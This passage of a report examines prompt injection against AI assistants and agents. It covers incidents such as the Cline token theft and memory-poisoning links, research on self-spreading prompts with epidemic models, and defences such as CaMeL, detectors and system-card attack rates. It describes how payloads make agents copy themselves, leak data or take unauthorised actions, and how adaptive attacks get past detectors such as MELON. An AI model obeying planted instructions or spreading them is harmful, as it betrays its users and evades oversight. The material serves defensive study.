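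The link between the bug report and the stolen token is an inference, though a good one. Khan found suspicious failures in the nightly publishing workflows between 31 January and 3 February, which fit the timing. Bargury is highly confident of the link, but Khan says only that whoever published the package had presumably exploited the same flaw, and Rizwan says that an attacker could have carried out the injection.

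If the inference is right, Cline is the clearest case here of prompt injection leading to an attack on many users. Unlike the stranger's mass mailing, this attack needed only one model to follow the payload once, because npm then distributed the result. The compliance rate hardly mattered, since the attacker could keep filing bug reports until one worked. He also knew more than a stranger usually would, because Cline is open source, so its prompt, choice of model and list of tools were public, and Khan had already tested the payload.

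Nx and Cline both let outsiders write a title that an automated workflow then processed, and in both projects the title led to the theft of a publishing token. Exploiting Nx required writing system commands, but plain English was enough for Cline. Nx could prevent a repeat by handling titles strictly as data. Cline had no equally reliable way to make Claude do that, so it removed the workflow and said that any future automation would not be able to run commands.

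### Links that change an assistant's memory

In February 2026, Microsoft reported on a practice it called AI recommendation poisoning. Some companies' websites have a button for summarising the page with an AI assistant. The button is a link with a prompt hidden in its address, and clicking it opens the user's assistant with the prompt already entered. Along with the request for a summary, the prompt can contain an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

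If the assistant has a memory and follows the request, the company may get an advantage in later conversations. Months after she has forgotten the button, Anna might ask which accounting software to buy. The manipulation would last, much as it did in Greshake and colleagues' test of an assistant that kept notes.

This practice falls between direct and indirect injection. A third party writes the prompt, but the assistant receives it as Anna's own message, so training a model to trust users more than web pages would not help. The developer could instead show Anna the full prompt before running it, or ask her before saving anything to memory.

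One button on a popular website could reach everyone who clicks it, at almost no extra cost to the company. But it is unknown how many people clicked such links, or how many assistants saved the request or later changed a recommendation because of it. A prompt on a real company's website is evidence of an attempt, but confirming harm would require comparing the advice people received with the advice they would have received otherwise.

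No single fix is enough, because each developer has to decide what a link may do, and a user whose assistant has already saved the request may have to find and delete it.

### False pages with no hidden instruction

People can also change an assistant's answers without giving it any instructions. In February 2026, a BBC reporter published an article on his own website with a made-up ranking of technology journalists by their ability to eat hot dogs, and put himself first. ChatGPT and Google's AI answers repeated his claims as fact.

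The models looked for information on the question and reported what they found, as their users wanted, so this isn't prompt injection. A filter that searches for hidden commands would detect nothing, and even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data could make the same mistake. To avoid it, the model would need to judge whether the source was reliable.

The reporter had chosen a subject that almost no other pages covered. Zscaler's fake DeBank site likewise fooled models only when they didn't have the real site. A product released last week might be just as easy to lie about, because few other pages would mention it.

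Anyone who asked the right question could have received the false answer, so the attacker wouldn't have needed to know who they were. Few people ask about journalists and hot dogs, however, and the test harmed nobody. It showed that a page can influence answers, but did not measure how often people ask questions that can be manipulated this way or whether they act on the answers.

### Counting the people affected

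The table brings together the numbers of people exposed, the causes, the harm and the repair times.

| Case | Exposure | What the prompt did | What ordinary flaws did | Confirmed harm | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Copilot was in use at over 10,000 businesses; no known attack on any of them | Got Copilot to collect private data and put it in an image address | Let the data out past two safeguards | None known | About 4 months |
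| Manus, 2026 | Users who had connected their email; no known attack | Got the agent to decode and run hidden code | Let code from an email run on the server | None known | Fixed; time unknown |
| Amazon Q, 2025 | Users who installed version 1.84.0; number unknown | Nothing, because the code never ran | Let the hacker add code to an official release | None | About a week |
| Nx, 2025 | About 6 million installations a week | Asked AI tools to help find data | Let attackers steal the publishing token | 2,180 accounts and 7,200 repositories exposed | 4–5 hours for the packages; leaks continued for days |
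| Cline, 2026 | About 4,000 downloads | Probably got Claude to run the attacker's code | Exposed the publishing token and left it active | Unwanted software installed; no known data theft | 39 days from report to removal of the workflow; about 8 hours for the package |
| Memory links, 2026 | People who clicked; number unknown | Asked assistants to trust a company | None needed | None established | No single repair |
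| BBC test, 2026 | People who asked about the subject; number unknown | No prompt | None needed | None | No single repair |

The Nx attack affected far fewer accounts than the package's installation figures would suggest. At 6 million installations a week, an average four-hour period would include about 140,000. The 2,180 affected accounts are about 1.5% of that, even including those affected in later rounds. Many installations would have used older, safe versions, and one computer can install the same package many times. But a single account can give an attacker access to hundreds of an organisation's repositories, so the number of accounts can understate the harm.

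The figure of 4,000 for Cline is StepSecurity's count of downloads, reported in Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* counts each download as a different programmer's computer, but automated build systems and security scanners also download packages. Microsoft saw only a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

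A low number of victims can also make an attack look less dangerous than it was. Cline's nightly publishing workflow held tokens for its command-line tool and for its editor extension, which had about 5 million installations. Khan found that these tokens could publish official releases. Cline cancelled the extension's tokens on 9 February, and its audit found no unauthorised versions. But if the attacker stole those tokens when the suspicious failures began on 31 January, the attacker could have used them to publish a malicious version of the extension for about nine days.

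## Can a planted prompt spread from agent to agent?

The tampered version of Cline reached its users through npm, a package registry. A self-spreading prompt wouldn't need a registry, because the agents that read it would pass it on to other agents.

Suppose the stranger's email tells Anna's assistant to copy the whole message, in hidden text, into every reply it drafts. Anna then writes to Ben, whose assistant reads her email. The prompt keeps spreading only if four things happen each time:

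1. An agent reads the payload.
2. The agent obeys it.
3. The agent copies the payload, in working order, into an email, document or message.
4. Another agent that is able to do the same reads the copy.

One complete round is called a hop. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues' mock assistant got as far as step 3 by emailing a payload to the user's contacts. Step 3 is often the hardest, because an assistant that summarises or rewrites text may drop the payload's instruction to copy itself.

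### The demonstrations of 2024

Cohen and colleagues demonstrated all four steps in March 2024 with a prompt they named Morris II. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes it as a jailbreak, an instruction to reproduce the prompt, and a malicious task. The target was an email assistant that stored incoming messages and looked up relevant ones whenever it drafted a reply. A poisoned message could sit in the mailbox until a related subject came up, then go out in a drafted reply along with private details from the victim's other mail.

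The team tested the attack on 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees. In one configuration, about one generated message in five compromised a new assistant. Nobody had to click anything, but the software had to store, retrieve and process the message automatically.

Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, studied agents that cooperate on a task by messaging each other. Malicious prompts copied themselves from agent to agent, even when the agents didn't share all their communications. Prompts can spread this way because the agents are supposed to act on each other's messages. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 ways of exploiting this in a six-agent system and reported that injections succeeded 31.2% of the time without special defences.

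The largest simulation used an image instead of text. In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated up to one million agents running LLaVA-1.5, an open model that can process images. Each agent had an album of images it had recently received. In every round, the simulation paired the agents at random, and one agent in each pair picked an image from its album and sent it with a question to the other, which saved the image. The team designed an image that agents would tend to pick whatever they were discussing, and that would make them produce harmful text. They put it in a single agent's album, and after 27 to 31 rounds almost all the agents were infected.

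Let *c* be the share of agents carrying the image, *β* the chance that a carrier passes it on when it questions a clean agent, and *γ* the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round. Then

d*c*/d*t* = *βc*(1 − *c*)/2 − *γc*

The first term counts new infections and the second counts recoveries. The 2 is there because only the questioner in each pair can pass the image on. While few agents are infected, 1 − *c* is close to one, so the infection grows if *β* is more than 2*γ* and otherwise dies out. An agent lost the image when newer images pushed it out of the album, so a shorter album meant faster recovery.

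Because this growth is exponential, a much larger population takes only slightly longer to infect. If every carrier passed the image on and none lost it, infecting a billion agents would take only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million. But every agent in the simulation ran the same model, met other agents at random in every round, and saved whatever they sent. The result shows how fast a payload could spread under nearly ideal conditions, which ordinary assistants don't meet.

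### Experiments on current agents

OpenClaw, the agent that Cline's attacker installed on people's computers, had more than 40,000 active instances in April 2026. It can join group chats, where it reads messages from people and other agents. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested an unmodified copy in a simulated chat. The payload was designed to make the agent copy it into a configuration file that OpenClaw loads at the start of every session. The agent would then receive the payload as part of its standing instructions and send it to others in the chat.

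Zhang and colleagues counted a trial as a success only if the agent saved the payload, carried it out after a restart and passed it on. Across five models, 63% of 2,250 trials succeeded, ranging from 40% on Kimi-K2.5 to 84% on Minimax-M2.5. An infected agent could try each target up to three times, rewording its request if the target hesitated. These retries raised the rate on DeepSeek-V3.2 from 54% to 78%.

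The team also measured how far an infection travelled by itself, stopping after five hops.

| How the payload travels | Success in single trials | Average length of chain |
|---|---|---|
| In a skill package that the agent recommends | 82% | 4.8 hops |
| On a web page that the agent links to | 51% | 4.1 hops |
| In a message that the agent writes | 55% | 3.0 hops |

A package or web page stays the same however many agents recommend it, but when agents had to repeat the payload in a message, they changed it a little each time. The payload lost its tone of authority, so a coordinator's directive might end up as a peer's suggestion. The chain tests seem to have used Minimax-M2.5, the most compliant of the five models, so chains on the others would probably be shorter.

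Hermes Agent, a separate framework, blocked the original versions of the payload every time. The team's redesigned versions succeeded in 57% of trials with Minimax-M2.5, compared with 91% for the closest equivalent on OpenClaw.

#### Spread through files

A planted prompt can spread between agents through the files their users exchange. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated groups of 3 to 12 people who shared ordinary files such as reports and code. Each person had a private assistant that couldn't contact the other assistants or see their memories. One file contained the planted prompt. To spread it, an assistant that read the file had to remember the instructions and later write them into a document on an unrelated subject, clearly enough for the next person's assistant to do the same.

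Assistants garbled the payload when they had to reproduce it from memory, so in the main experiments the payload told them to send every new document to an outside service run by the attacker, which inserted a fresh copy. In the larger simulations with GPT-5.6 Luna, the infection reached 60–80% of the assistants and travelled up to eight hops. Luna had also been the weakest of the five models in the Radware and Technion test.

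This attack works only if an assistant can send files to an unknown website. OpenClaw, which the experiment used, allows that by default, but a company can block it. The attacker would then have to rely on the assistants' own copying, which was much less reliable. The team also used an AI agent to refine the payload separately for each target model, so the results don't show how well one payload would spread among assistants running different models.

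*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) reports a payload that travelled three hops between different agent frameworks without being adapted to each one. To keep it working, Zha and Wang had one model write payloads, another summarise and paraphrase them as an agent might, and a third judge whether the instructions had survived. They withheld the frameworks' names while the developers worked on fixes, and described compliance as "high" or "lower" without giving rates, so other researchers can't yet check how reliable the attack is.

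Microsoft's Copilot for Word, a commercial product, has the same weakness. The security researcher Håkon Måløy hid instructions in a Word document in tiny white text. Joos (2026), in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*, explains that Copilot strips out colour and font size before processing a document, so the model receives the hidden text as ordinary text. If someone uses the document as a source for a new one, Copilot follows the instructions and copies them into the new file, which can then infect others. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour in March 2026, but two attempts to fix it failed. Måløy published after 144 days, while the flaw was still unfixed, but withheld the payload. Each step of the spread still requires a person to reuse an infected file.

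### One model at two points in a pipeline

A chain also breaks if one agent drops the payload. In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang and Zhang (2026) put a unique code in each payload to track how far it got. In their relay test, one agent read a poisoned web page and wrote a summary to a shared memory. A second agent read the memory and sent a report.

When Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the summary, the code never reached the memory in 40 runs. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek's chat model copied it every time, and GPT-5-mini copied it in 3 of 20 runs. Wang and Zhang then mixed models in a smaller test with PDF files. Haiku again kept the code out of memory when it did the writing. But when another model had written the payload into memory and Haiku read it, Haiku sent the code on in two of three runs. Wang and Zhang suggest that Claude models filter what they write to memory but not what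 they read from it.

Three runs are too few to establish that, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 21% to 94%. The paper's other results also count against a simple rule about reading. When Wang and Zhang put payloads directly into memory, neither Claude model obeyed any of them.

The wording in the memory may matter more. GPT-4o-mini obeyed the visible PDF payload in all three runs when DeepSeek had written the memory, but never when another copy of GPT-4o-mini had. Wang and Zhang think DeepSeek may have copied the instruction word for word while GPT-4o-mini paraphrased it. The Claude models' perfect score as writers can be explained just by good summarising, since a good summary of a web page would leave out a stray command. A developer could still use this by having a model that summarises well rewrite everything before other agents read it.

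### How memory and documents prolong an infection

If Anna's assistant forgot everything when she closed the window, it could infect others only during that session. *The Promptware Kill Chain* distinguishes two ways a payload can last longer. It can stay in a stored email or document and become active whenever the software retrieves that item. Or the assistant can save it to long-term memory, as with the links that write to memory, so that it becomes part of every later conversation.

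OpenClaw's configuration file works like long-term memory. Zhang and colleagues restarted infected agents five times in each of 90 trials, and the payload was still in the file every time. The agents carried out the payload again after 78–90% of restarts, depending on how it had arrived. Zha and Wang put their payload in files that agents check on a schedule for work to do. The agent reads the payload again at the next check, even if nobody has sent it a message.

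An infected agent may show no sign of infection. When Zhang and colleagues stopped agents from running the payload's system commands, the harmful part of the attack failed completely. But agents still saved the payload in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%, almost as often as when the commands could run. Only a sandbox that discarded changes to the configuration file stopped the spread.

Shared documents make cleaning up harder. Anna can delete everything her assistant has remembered and still have an infected report in her files. Her assistant may pick up the payload again the next time it uses that report, and so may the assistant of anyone she has sent the report to.

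### An epidemic model

Epidemiologists use *R* for the average number of new infections that each infection causes. A simple version for planted prompts is

*R* = *contacts* × *vulnerable* × *complies* × *forwards*

Here *contacts* is the number of other agents that read an infected agent's output, and *vulnerable* is the share of those agents running software the payload could work in. *Complies* is the compliance rate, and *forwards* is the share of complying agents that send the payload on without waiting for a person's approval.

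Suppose, with invented figures, that an infected assistant reaches 50 others. A fifth are vulnerable, 5% of those comply, and half of those forward the payload without approval. Then *R* is 50 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each infection the attacker starts leads to 0.25 more, those lead to 0.0625 more, and so on. If *R* is below one, the total is

1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1 / (1 − *R*)

With *R* at 0.25, each directly infected agent leads to about 1.3 infected agents, including itself. An attacker who directly infected 1,000 assistants would get about 333 more from the spread, which is hardly worth the effort of making the payload copy itself. With *R* at 0.9, the attacker would get 9,000 more.

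| Change from the starting case | *R* | What happens to each seed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | Ends at about 1.3 infected agents |
| Compliance rises from 5% to 30% | 1.5 | Can keep growing |
| The infection lasts five times as long and reaches 250 agents | 1.25 | Can keep growing |
| Compliance rises to 30%, but only a tenth forward without approval | 0.3 | Ends at about 1.4 infected agents |

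If the other figures stay the same, *R* reaches one at a compliance rate of 20%. Memory can push *R* above one without making any model more likely to comply, because an infected assistant has time to reach more of the others. Approval steps lower *R*.

An *R* above one doesn't guarantee an outbreak. At an *R* of 1.5, if each contact has the same independent chance of infection, a single seed dies out about 41% of the time because the first few infected agents happen to infect nobody. With ten seeds, at least one would almost certainly keep spreading.

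#### Estimates of R

Zhang and colleagues estimated an *R* of 2.0 to 4.2 for OpenClaw by multiplying the attack's success rate on each model by five contacts. They projected that at least 95% of 40,000 instances would stay infected if operators cleaned up 5% of the infected ones in each cycle, and 37–58% if they cleaned up half. The success rates come from their experiments, but they assumed that each infected agent had five contacts, that every contact was vulnerable, and that infected agents kept finding new ones to infect.

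The spread depends heavily on that last assumption. If an agent talks to the same five others every day and only one of them runs vulnerable software, it can infect only that one, however often it repeats the message. Real group chats may be more like this than like a series of meetings with new agents. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread outside their test, since ordinary messages would surround the payload and people might notice an agent asking others to edit their configuration.

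*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which applies epidemic models to agents, lists repeated contacts among the things that can move the threshold. It concludes that researchers have to estimate *R* for each deployment and can't calculate it from a benchmark score. Its other reasons apply to the simple formula too:

- **Failures have shared causes.** A compliance rate of 5% could mean that one model in 20 always complies, in which case the payload could spread freely among users of that model.
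- **Agents differ in whom they contact.** If Anna has ten colleagues with the same assistant as hers, all vulnerable, with 30% compliance and half forwarding, *R* inside her company is 1.5. A payload could infect much of the company and still die out everywhere else.
- **Rules can block particular steps.** A company may let assistants share files internally but require approval for outside email.

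The formula also keeps all four factors constant. Paraphrasing can weaken a payload at every hop, which lowers compliance as the chain gets longer. The vulnerable share may also fall to zero once a developer fixes a shared product.

### What the promptware account adds

*The Promptware Kill Chain*, co-written by the security expert Bruce Schneier, argues that prompt injection has developed into a kind of malware. An ordinary injection compromises one application, while an injection that can move to other systems may compromise many. The paper supports its argument with a review of 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. None of the three from 2023 involved movement to another agent, application or system, but three of the 12 from 2024 did, as did eight of the 21 after that.

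The paper is inconsistent about how many attacks reached at least four of its seven stages. Its abstract gives at least 21, its introduction at least 15, and its table adds up to 22. No attack reached more than five stages.

These numbers can't be used to estimate how common multi-stage attacks are, because the paper chose prominent cases of what attackers and researchers have shown to be possible. Movement also doesn't require self-spreading. In several of the 11 cases, the attack used one application's permissions to control another on the same device. Only four involved a payload that copied itself: Morris II, Prompt Infection, AgentHopper (which spread through code repositories) and ZombieAgent (which targeted ChatGPT). The trend is still informative because it follows the arrival of memory and tools in ordinary assistants, and a self-spreading prompt needs memory to persist and tools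 to spread.

### Has one spread outside a test?

*The Promptware Kill Chain* and the later experiments report no self-spreading prompt that infected people's agents outside a test. The three cases that the paper classes as AI worms were all demonstrations. Måløy's worm worked on a real product, but he isn't known to have released it. The attacks on Nx and Cline spread through npm, not through agents copying prompts.

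News about "AI worms" can mislead because the phrase also refers to attacks carried out by a language model. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a program that uses a language model to find weaknesses in each computer it reaches, break in and start a new copy of itself. CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices* reports an October 2026 warning from Anthropic that small models may be months away from copying themselves across household devices. Neither is evidence that a planted prompt can spread through other people's assistants.

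An outbreak might be most likely on a network built for agents, such as the social network Moltbook, where agents post and read one another's messages. Agents there have many contacts, and often no person reads a post before it goes out. Zhang and colleagues mention Moltbook as a place where OpenClaw agents meet, but they ran their experiments on isolated private networks and surveyed configuration files on GitHub, not Moltbook posts. *Share-Borne AI Virus* mentions an experiment in which Wu and colleagues tried to spread a payload through agents' social media posts, but the payload never made a second hop. One failed experiment can't rule out an outbreak on Moltbook, and a payload that spread only a hop or two there could easily go unnoticed.

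## How far do defences limit the reach of an attack?

The stranger's email harms Anna only if her assistant reads it, obeys it and has a tool the stranger can misuse. Ordinary spam filters already lower the chance that the assistant reads it, and Google claims that Gmail's defences block more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. Defences designed for language models mostly either make the model obey less often or limit what it can do when it obeys.

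In the formula *S* = *N* × *e* × *c* × *k* × *p*, the first kind of defence lowers the compliance rate *c*, and the second lowers *k*, the share of complying assistants with a useful capability. Halving either one halves the number of victims. A developer can set *k* to zero for a particular action by removing the tool it requires, but can only estimate *c*, by attacking the model and counting the successes.

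### Making the model obey less often

OpenAI is one of the developers that train models to rank instructions by source. It uses GPT-Red, a model that writes attacks, to find weaknesses in its products, then trains them to resist those attacks. The training works better against direct attacks, which users type, than against indirect ones, which are in text the model fetches. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded on GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 3.77% of its indirect ones. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the rate for indirect attacks has since fallen to 0.21% on GPT-6 Astra.

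Developers can also add reminders to the context. Google surrounds the content that its Gemini assistant reads with instructions to stick to the user's task and ignore any others.

A detector is a separate program, usually a smaller model, that reads the email before the agent does and removes it if it looks like an injection. Google trains its detectors on a catalogue of known attacks. Other detectors examine what the agent is about to do. Task Shield, for example, checks whether each instruction and tool call serves the user's goal. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports Task Shield's results on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with planted attacks. 2.07% of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 69.79% of its legitimate tasks. The completion rate matters because an agent that refused every task would also stop every attack.

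*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* also repeats a replication study's warning that testers should report whether the agent was able to carry out the attack. If the agent had no tool for sending mail, its failure to forward the invoices can't be used to measure its compliance rate.

### When the attacker adapts

Researchers usually test a defence by running a published collection of attacks against the defended model and counting how many succeed. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that such tests are misleading, and they support the claim by breaking 12 published defences. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

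Their automated attacks all repeat the same loop. A program proposes payloads, tries them on the defended model, scores how close each one came to working, and uses the scores to propose better ones. In one version, a language model keeps rewriting the most promising payloads. In another, the attacking model's weights change as it learns what works. The team also held a contest with more than 500 human attackers.

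Ten of the 12 defences were meant to stop prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text so that the model knows which part to trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to keep instructions and data apart | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injections | 96% |
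| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detectors | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from repeating a secret key | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 76–95% |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. The remaining two defences, meant to stop jailbreaks, failed 96–100% of the time.

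The defence MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent tries the same action both times, something in the tools' output must have caused it, because the second run didn't include the user's request. An automated search that used no information about MELON still beat it 76% of the time, by finding payloads that worked only in the normal run. Given a full description of MELON, the search found payloads that did nothing if the model was only summarising, and its success rate rose to 95%.

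Many of the payloads that got past the detectors presented the harmful action as a routine company procedure, much like the emails that worked best in Tan and colleagues' phishing tests. A detector strict enough to catch these payloads would also block a lot of legitimate office email.

Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks overstates its protection, partly because the defence's designers have often seen those attacks, or similar ones, and built the defence around them. The test also averages results over payloads written for other systems, while a real attacker will pick the one that works, or write another if none does.

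Nasr and colleagues don't show that the stranger would succeed 95% of the time, though, because they assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power whose search could use the detector's suspicion score for each payload. The stranger can practise on his own account, but a commercial product won't usually show him that score. Most of the payloads that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web were crude commands of the kind that detectors are trained to recognise. Nasr and colleagues themselves think detectors are worth having because they stop unsophisticated attacks and take few resources to run.

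All 12 defences try either to stop the model from obeying an attacker's instructions or to detect when an attack has redirected it. None restricts in advance what the model may do after it reads untrusted text.

### Limiting what an obedient model can do

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input should be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. This is close to the rule about privileges that David C passed on. If Anna only wants a summary of her mail, the developer can leave out the agent's tool for sending mail.

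The developer also has to block less obvious ways for data to get out. Google says EchoLeak's image trick wouldn't work on Gemini, which doesn't display images from external URLs. Gemini also removes suspicious links from its answers.

Some assistants do need to send mail or spend money, and the usual safeguard is to ask the user first. Gemini, for example, asks for confirmation before deleting calendar events. OpenAI tested this kind of safeguard in simulated workplaces with confusing permissions and ambiguous instructions. The tests measured how often agents took actions that nobody had authorised, though they weren't specifically injection tests. A confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and ask, cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. On Astra the rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, but data leaks stayed about the same (4.3% without the policy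 and 4.5% with it).

A policy written in the model's context works only if the model follows it. Software that refuses to send an email until the user clicks a button doesn't depend on the model in this way. But the user has to understand what they are approving, and if the assistant asks them twenty times a day, they'll probably stop reading the requests.

Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) describes two Anthropic safeguards, a classifier that screens a coding agent's actions before they run and an open-source sandbox for security teams. An attacker could try to fool the classifier, since it is also a model, but a sandbox restricts what a program can reach even if an attacker has fooled the model.

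### One request through CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL, the best-known design of this kind, in 2025. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* describes CaMeL as dividing work between a privileged model, which processes only trusted instructions, and a quarantined model, which handles untrusted data. A custom interpreter (a program that carries out instructions one at a time) enforces rules about where data may go.

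Suppose Anna asks her assistant to send her accountant the total from Ben's latest invoice.

1. The privileged model receives Anna's request but none of her mail. It writes a short program: find Ben's latest invoice, extract the total, look up the accountant in the address book, and send the total to that address.
2. The interpreter starts the program. It fetches the email and labels the text as coming from outside.
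3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns the total. It has no tools.
4. The interpreter puts the same label on the total, because the total came from the email.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks its rules. If data with this label may go to an address from Anna's own address book, it sends the message. Otherwise it stops or asks her.

Now suppose the invoice is a fake from the stranger, with a payload asking for all of Anna's other invoices. The payload may completely fool the quarantined model, but that model can't send mail. The program has no step that forwards other invoices, and the privileged model can't add one in response to the payload, which it never receives. In this respect the design works much like a parameterised query.

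The stranger can still make the quarantined model return the wrong total, so the accountant might receive £9,000 instead of £900. "Defeating Prompt Injections by Design" claims that CaMeL's security is provable, but this can only mean that the interpreter will enforce the rules, not that the rules are sensible or the email is honest.

The design also doesn't suit every request. Anna may want her assistant to read Ben's to-do list and start on the tasks, but the privileged model would have to write the program without knowing what they were. If she let the list determine the program, Ben could again control the assistant's actions, and so could anyone able to impersonate him. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* openly accepts this limitation, since its designs deliberately restrict an agent's ability to perform arbitrary tasks. Somebody also has to write rules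 for every tool that are strict enough to stop data from leaking but not so strict that they keep interrupting Anna.

CaMeL was not among the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. Rewording the payload would help an attacker less against CaMeL than it did against those defences, because even complete control of the quarantined model would give the attacker no tools to use. Looking for a careless rule or a mistake in the interpreter would work better. Aim's researchers used ordinary software flaws of that sort to get data out of Copilot, but programmers usually know how to fix such flaws once they find them.

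### What the latest system cards report

Developers now publish attack success rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The rates depend heavily on what the agent was doing, how many attempts the attacker had and which safeguards were on. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 worked in a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts at one attack failed. When it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

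Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that the model, released in September 2026, is more resistant to injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) is more cautious. It states that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Opus 5's results are still a reasonable guide to how Opus 5.5 does on the same tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports those results, and the table sets them beside OpenAI's figures for Astra and the result for Google's Gemini 4 Argon from Gray Swan's public tracker.

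| Model | Who ran the test | Conditions | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | Up to 15 attempts per scenario | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, on browser agents | No extra safeguards | 3.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, on browser agents | Auto Mode on, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, with 1,810 attacks | Up to 15 attempts per scenario, safeguards on | 8.5% |
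| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, with GPT-Red | Average over all attacks | 0.21% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan, for its tracker | 15 attacks per case | 2.3% |

We can't rank the models by the last column because its results come from two versions of Gray Swan's benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol was tested on both, with 15 attempts each time. Attackers succeeded in 20.0% of scenarios in the version that Anthropic reported and 27.0% in the one OpenAI reported, which used a larger and more recent set of attacks. Astra's 8.5% comes from the version that OpenAI reported, so we can compare it with Sol's 27.0% but not with Opus 5's 2.0%.

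Even the ranking of models by robustness can change from one test to another. In OpenAI's test with GPT-Red, the small model GPT-5.6 Luna resisted indirect attacks slightly better than Sol, at 2.94% against 3.77%. On Gray Swan's benchmark, however, Sol was the most robust of the GPT-5.6 models, according to the passage that Schneier quotes from Anthropic's card.

Measured success rates also depend on who writes the attacks. From Sol to Astra, the success rate fell 18-fold in OpenAI's own test but only about threefold in Gray Swan's. The two tests count success differently, which may explain a little of the gap, but a more likely explanation is that OpenAI trained Astra to resist GPT-Red and then used GPT-Red to test it. Nasr and colleagues note that image-recognition models did become robust when trained against attacks that kept improving during training, but only to the kinds of attack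 used. Astra's results fit that pattern, though a threefold improvement against other people's attacks is still substantial.

#### How much the safeguards contribute

Opus 5's 0% attack success rate depends on Auto Mode, which adds two layers of defence to the model. One scans incoming text for hidden instructions, and the other blocks dangerous actions before they run. The 0% comes from 129 scenarios. Even if those were a fair sample of everything an attacker might try, the result would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3%.

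Older results show that a product can have safeguards that barely reduce attacks. In 2025, Anthropic tested its browser extension against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time on Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that attacks on a later model, Opus 4.8, succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The rise from 8.0% to 31.5% probably reflects a harder test rather than a more vulnerable model. Most of the protection came from the software around the model, so a company that connects the same model to its own tools may not get it.

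The Decoder says that an attacker has to get past Auto Mode's two layers independently, which may be optimistic. Suppose, with invented figures, that the scanner misses 10% of payloads and the action filter misses 5%. If their errors are unrelated, only 0.5% get past both. But a payload that describes theft as a routine office procedure might get past both for the same reason. If the filter misses only payloads that the scanner also misses, the rate is 5%. Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of detectors as well as single ones.

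*Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that defences in the prompt and in the model had limitations in real applications. The study sent 143,745 queries across eight test settings that included 37 real applications. These applications were more vulnerable than the setups researchers normally use, and simple attack instructions worked better than elaborate ones.

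### One provider, many users

Because a few companies' models answer most people's questions, a payload that works on a popular assistant can affect millions of people. But the company that runs the assistant can also protect all of them with one fix.

Whether an attack reaches fewer people when users share one provider or are spread across several depends on how long repairs take. Suppose, with invented figures, that everyone uses one assistant and a planted web page affects 1,000 of them a day. If the provider fixes the problem in a week, the page affects 7,000 people. If the same users were divided equally among ten providers and the attack worked on three of the ten assistants, it would affect only 300 people a day, but the total would reach 18,000 if those three providers took 60 days to notice and fix it. In this example, the single provider is better for users if it fixes the problem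 in less than 18 days.

The documented repair times fall on both sides of that line, from about a week for Amazon Q to about four months for EchoLeak. If the single provider in the example had taken about four months, it would have had 120,000 victims. EchoLeak has no known victims, because the researchers kept the flaw private until Microsoft had fixed it. These times measure how quickly companies respond to a private report or a tampered release, not to a mass injection already under way.

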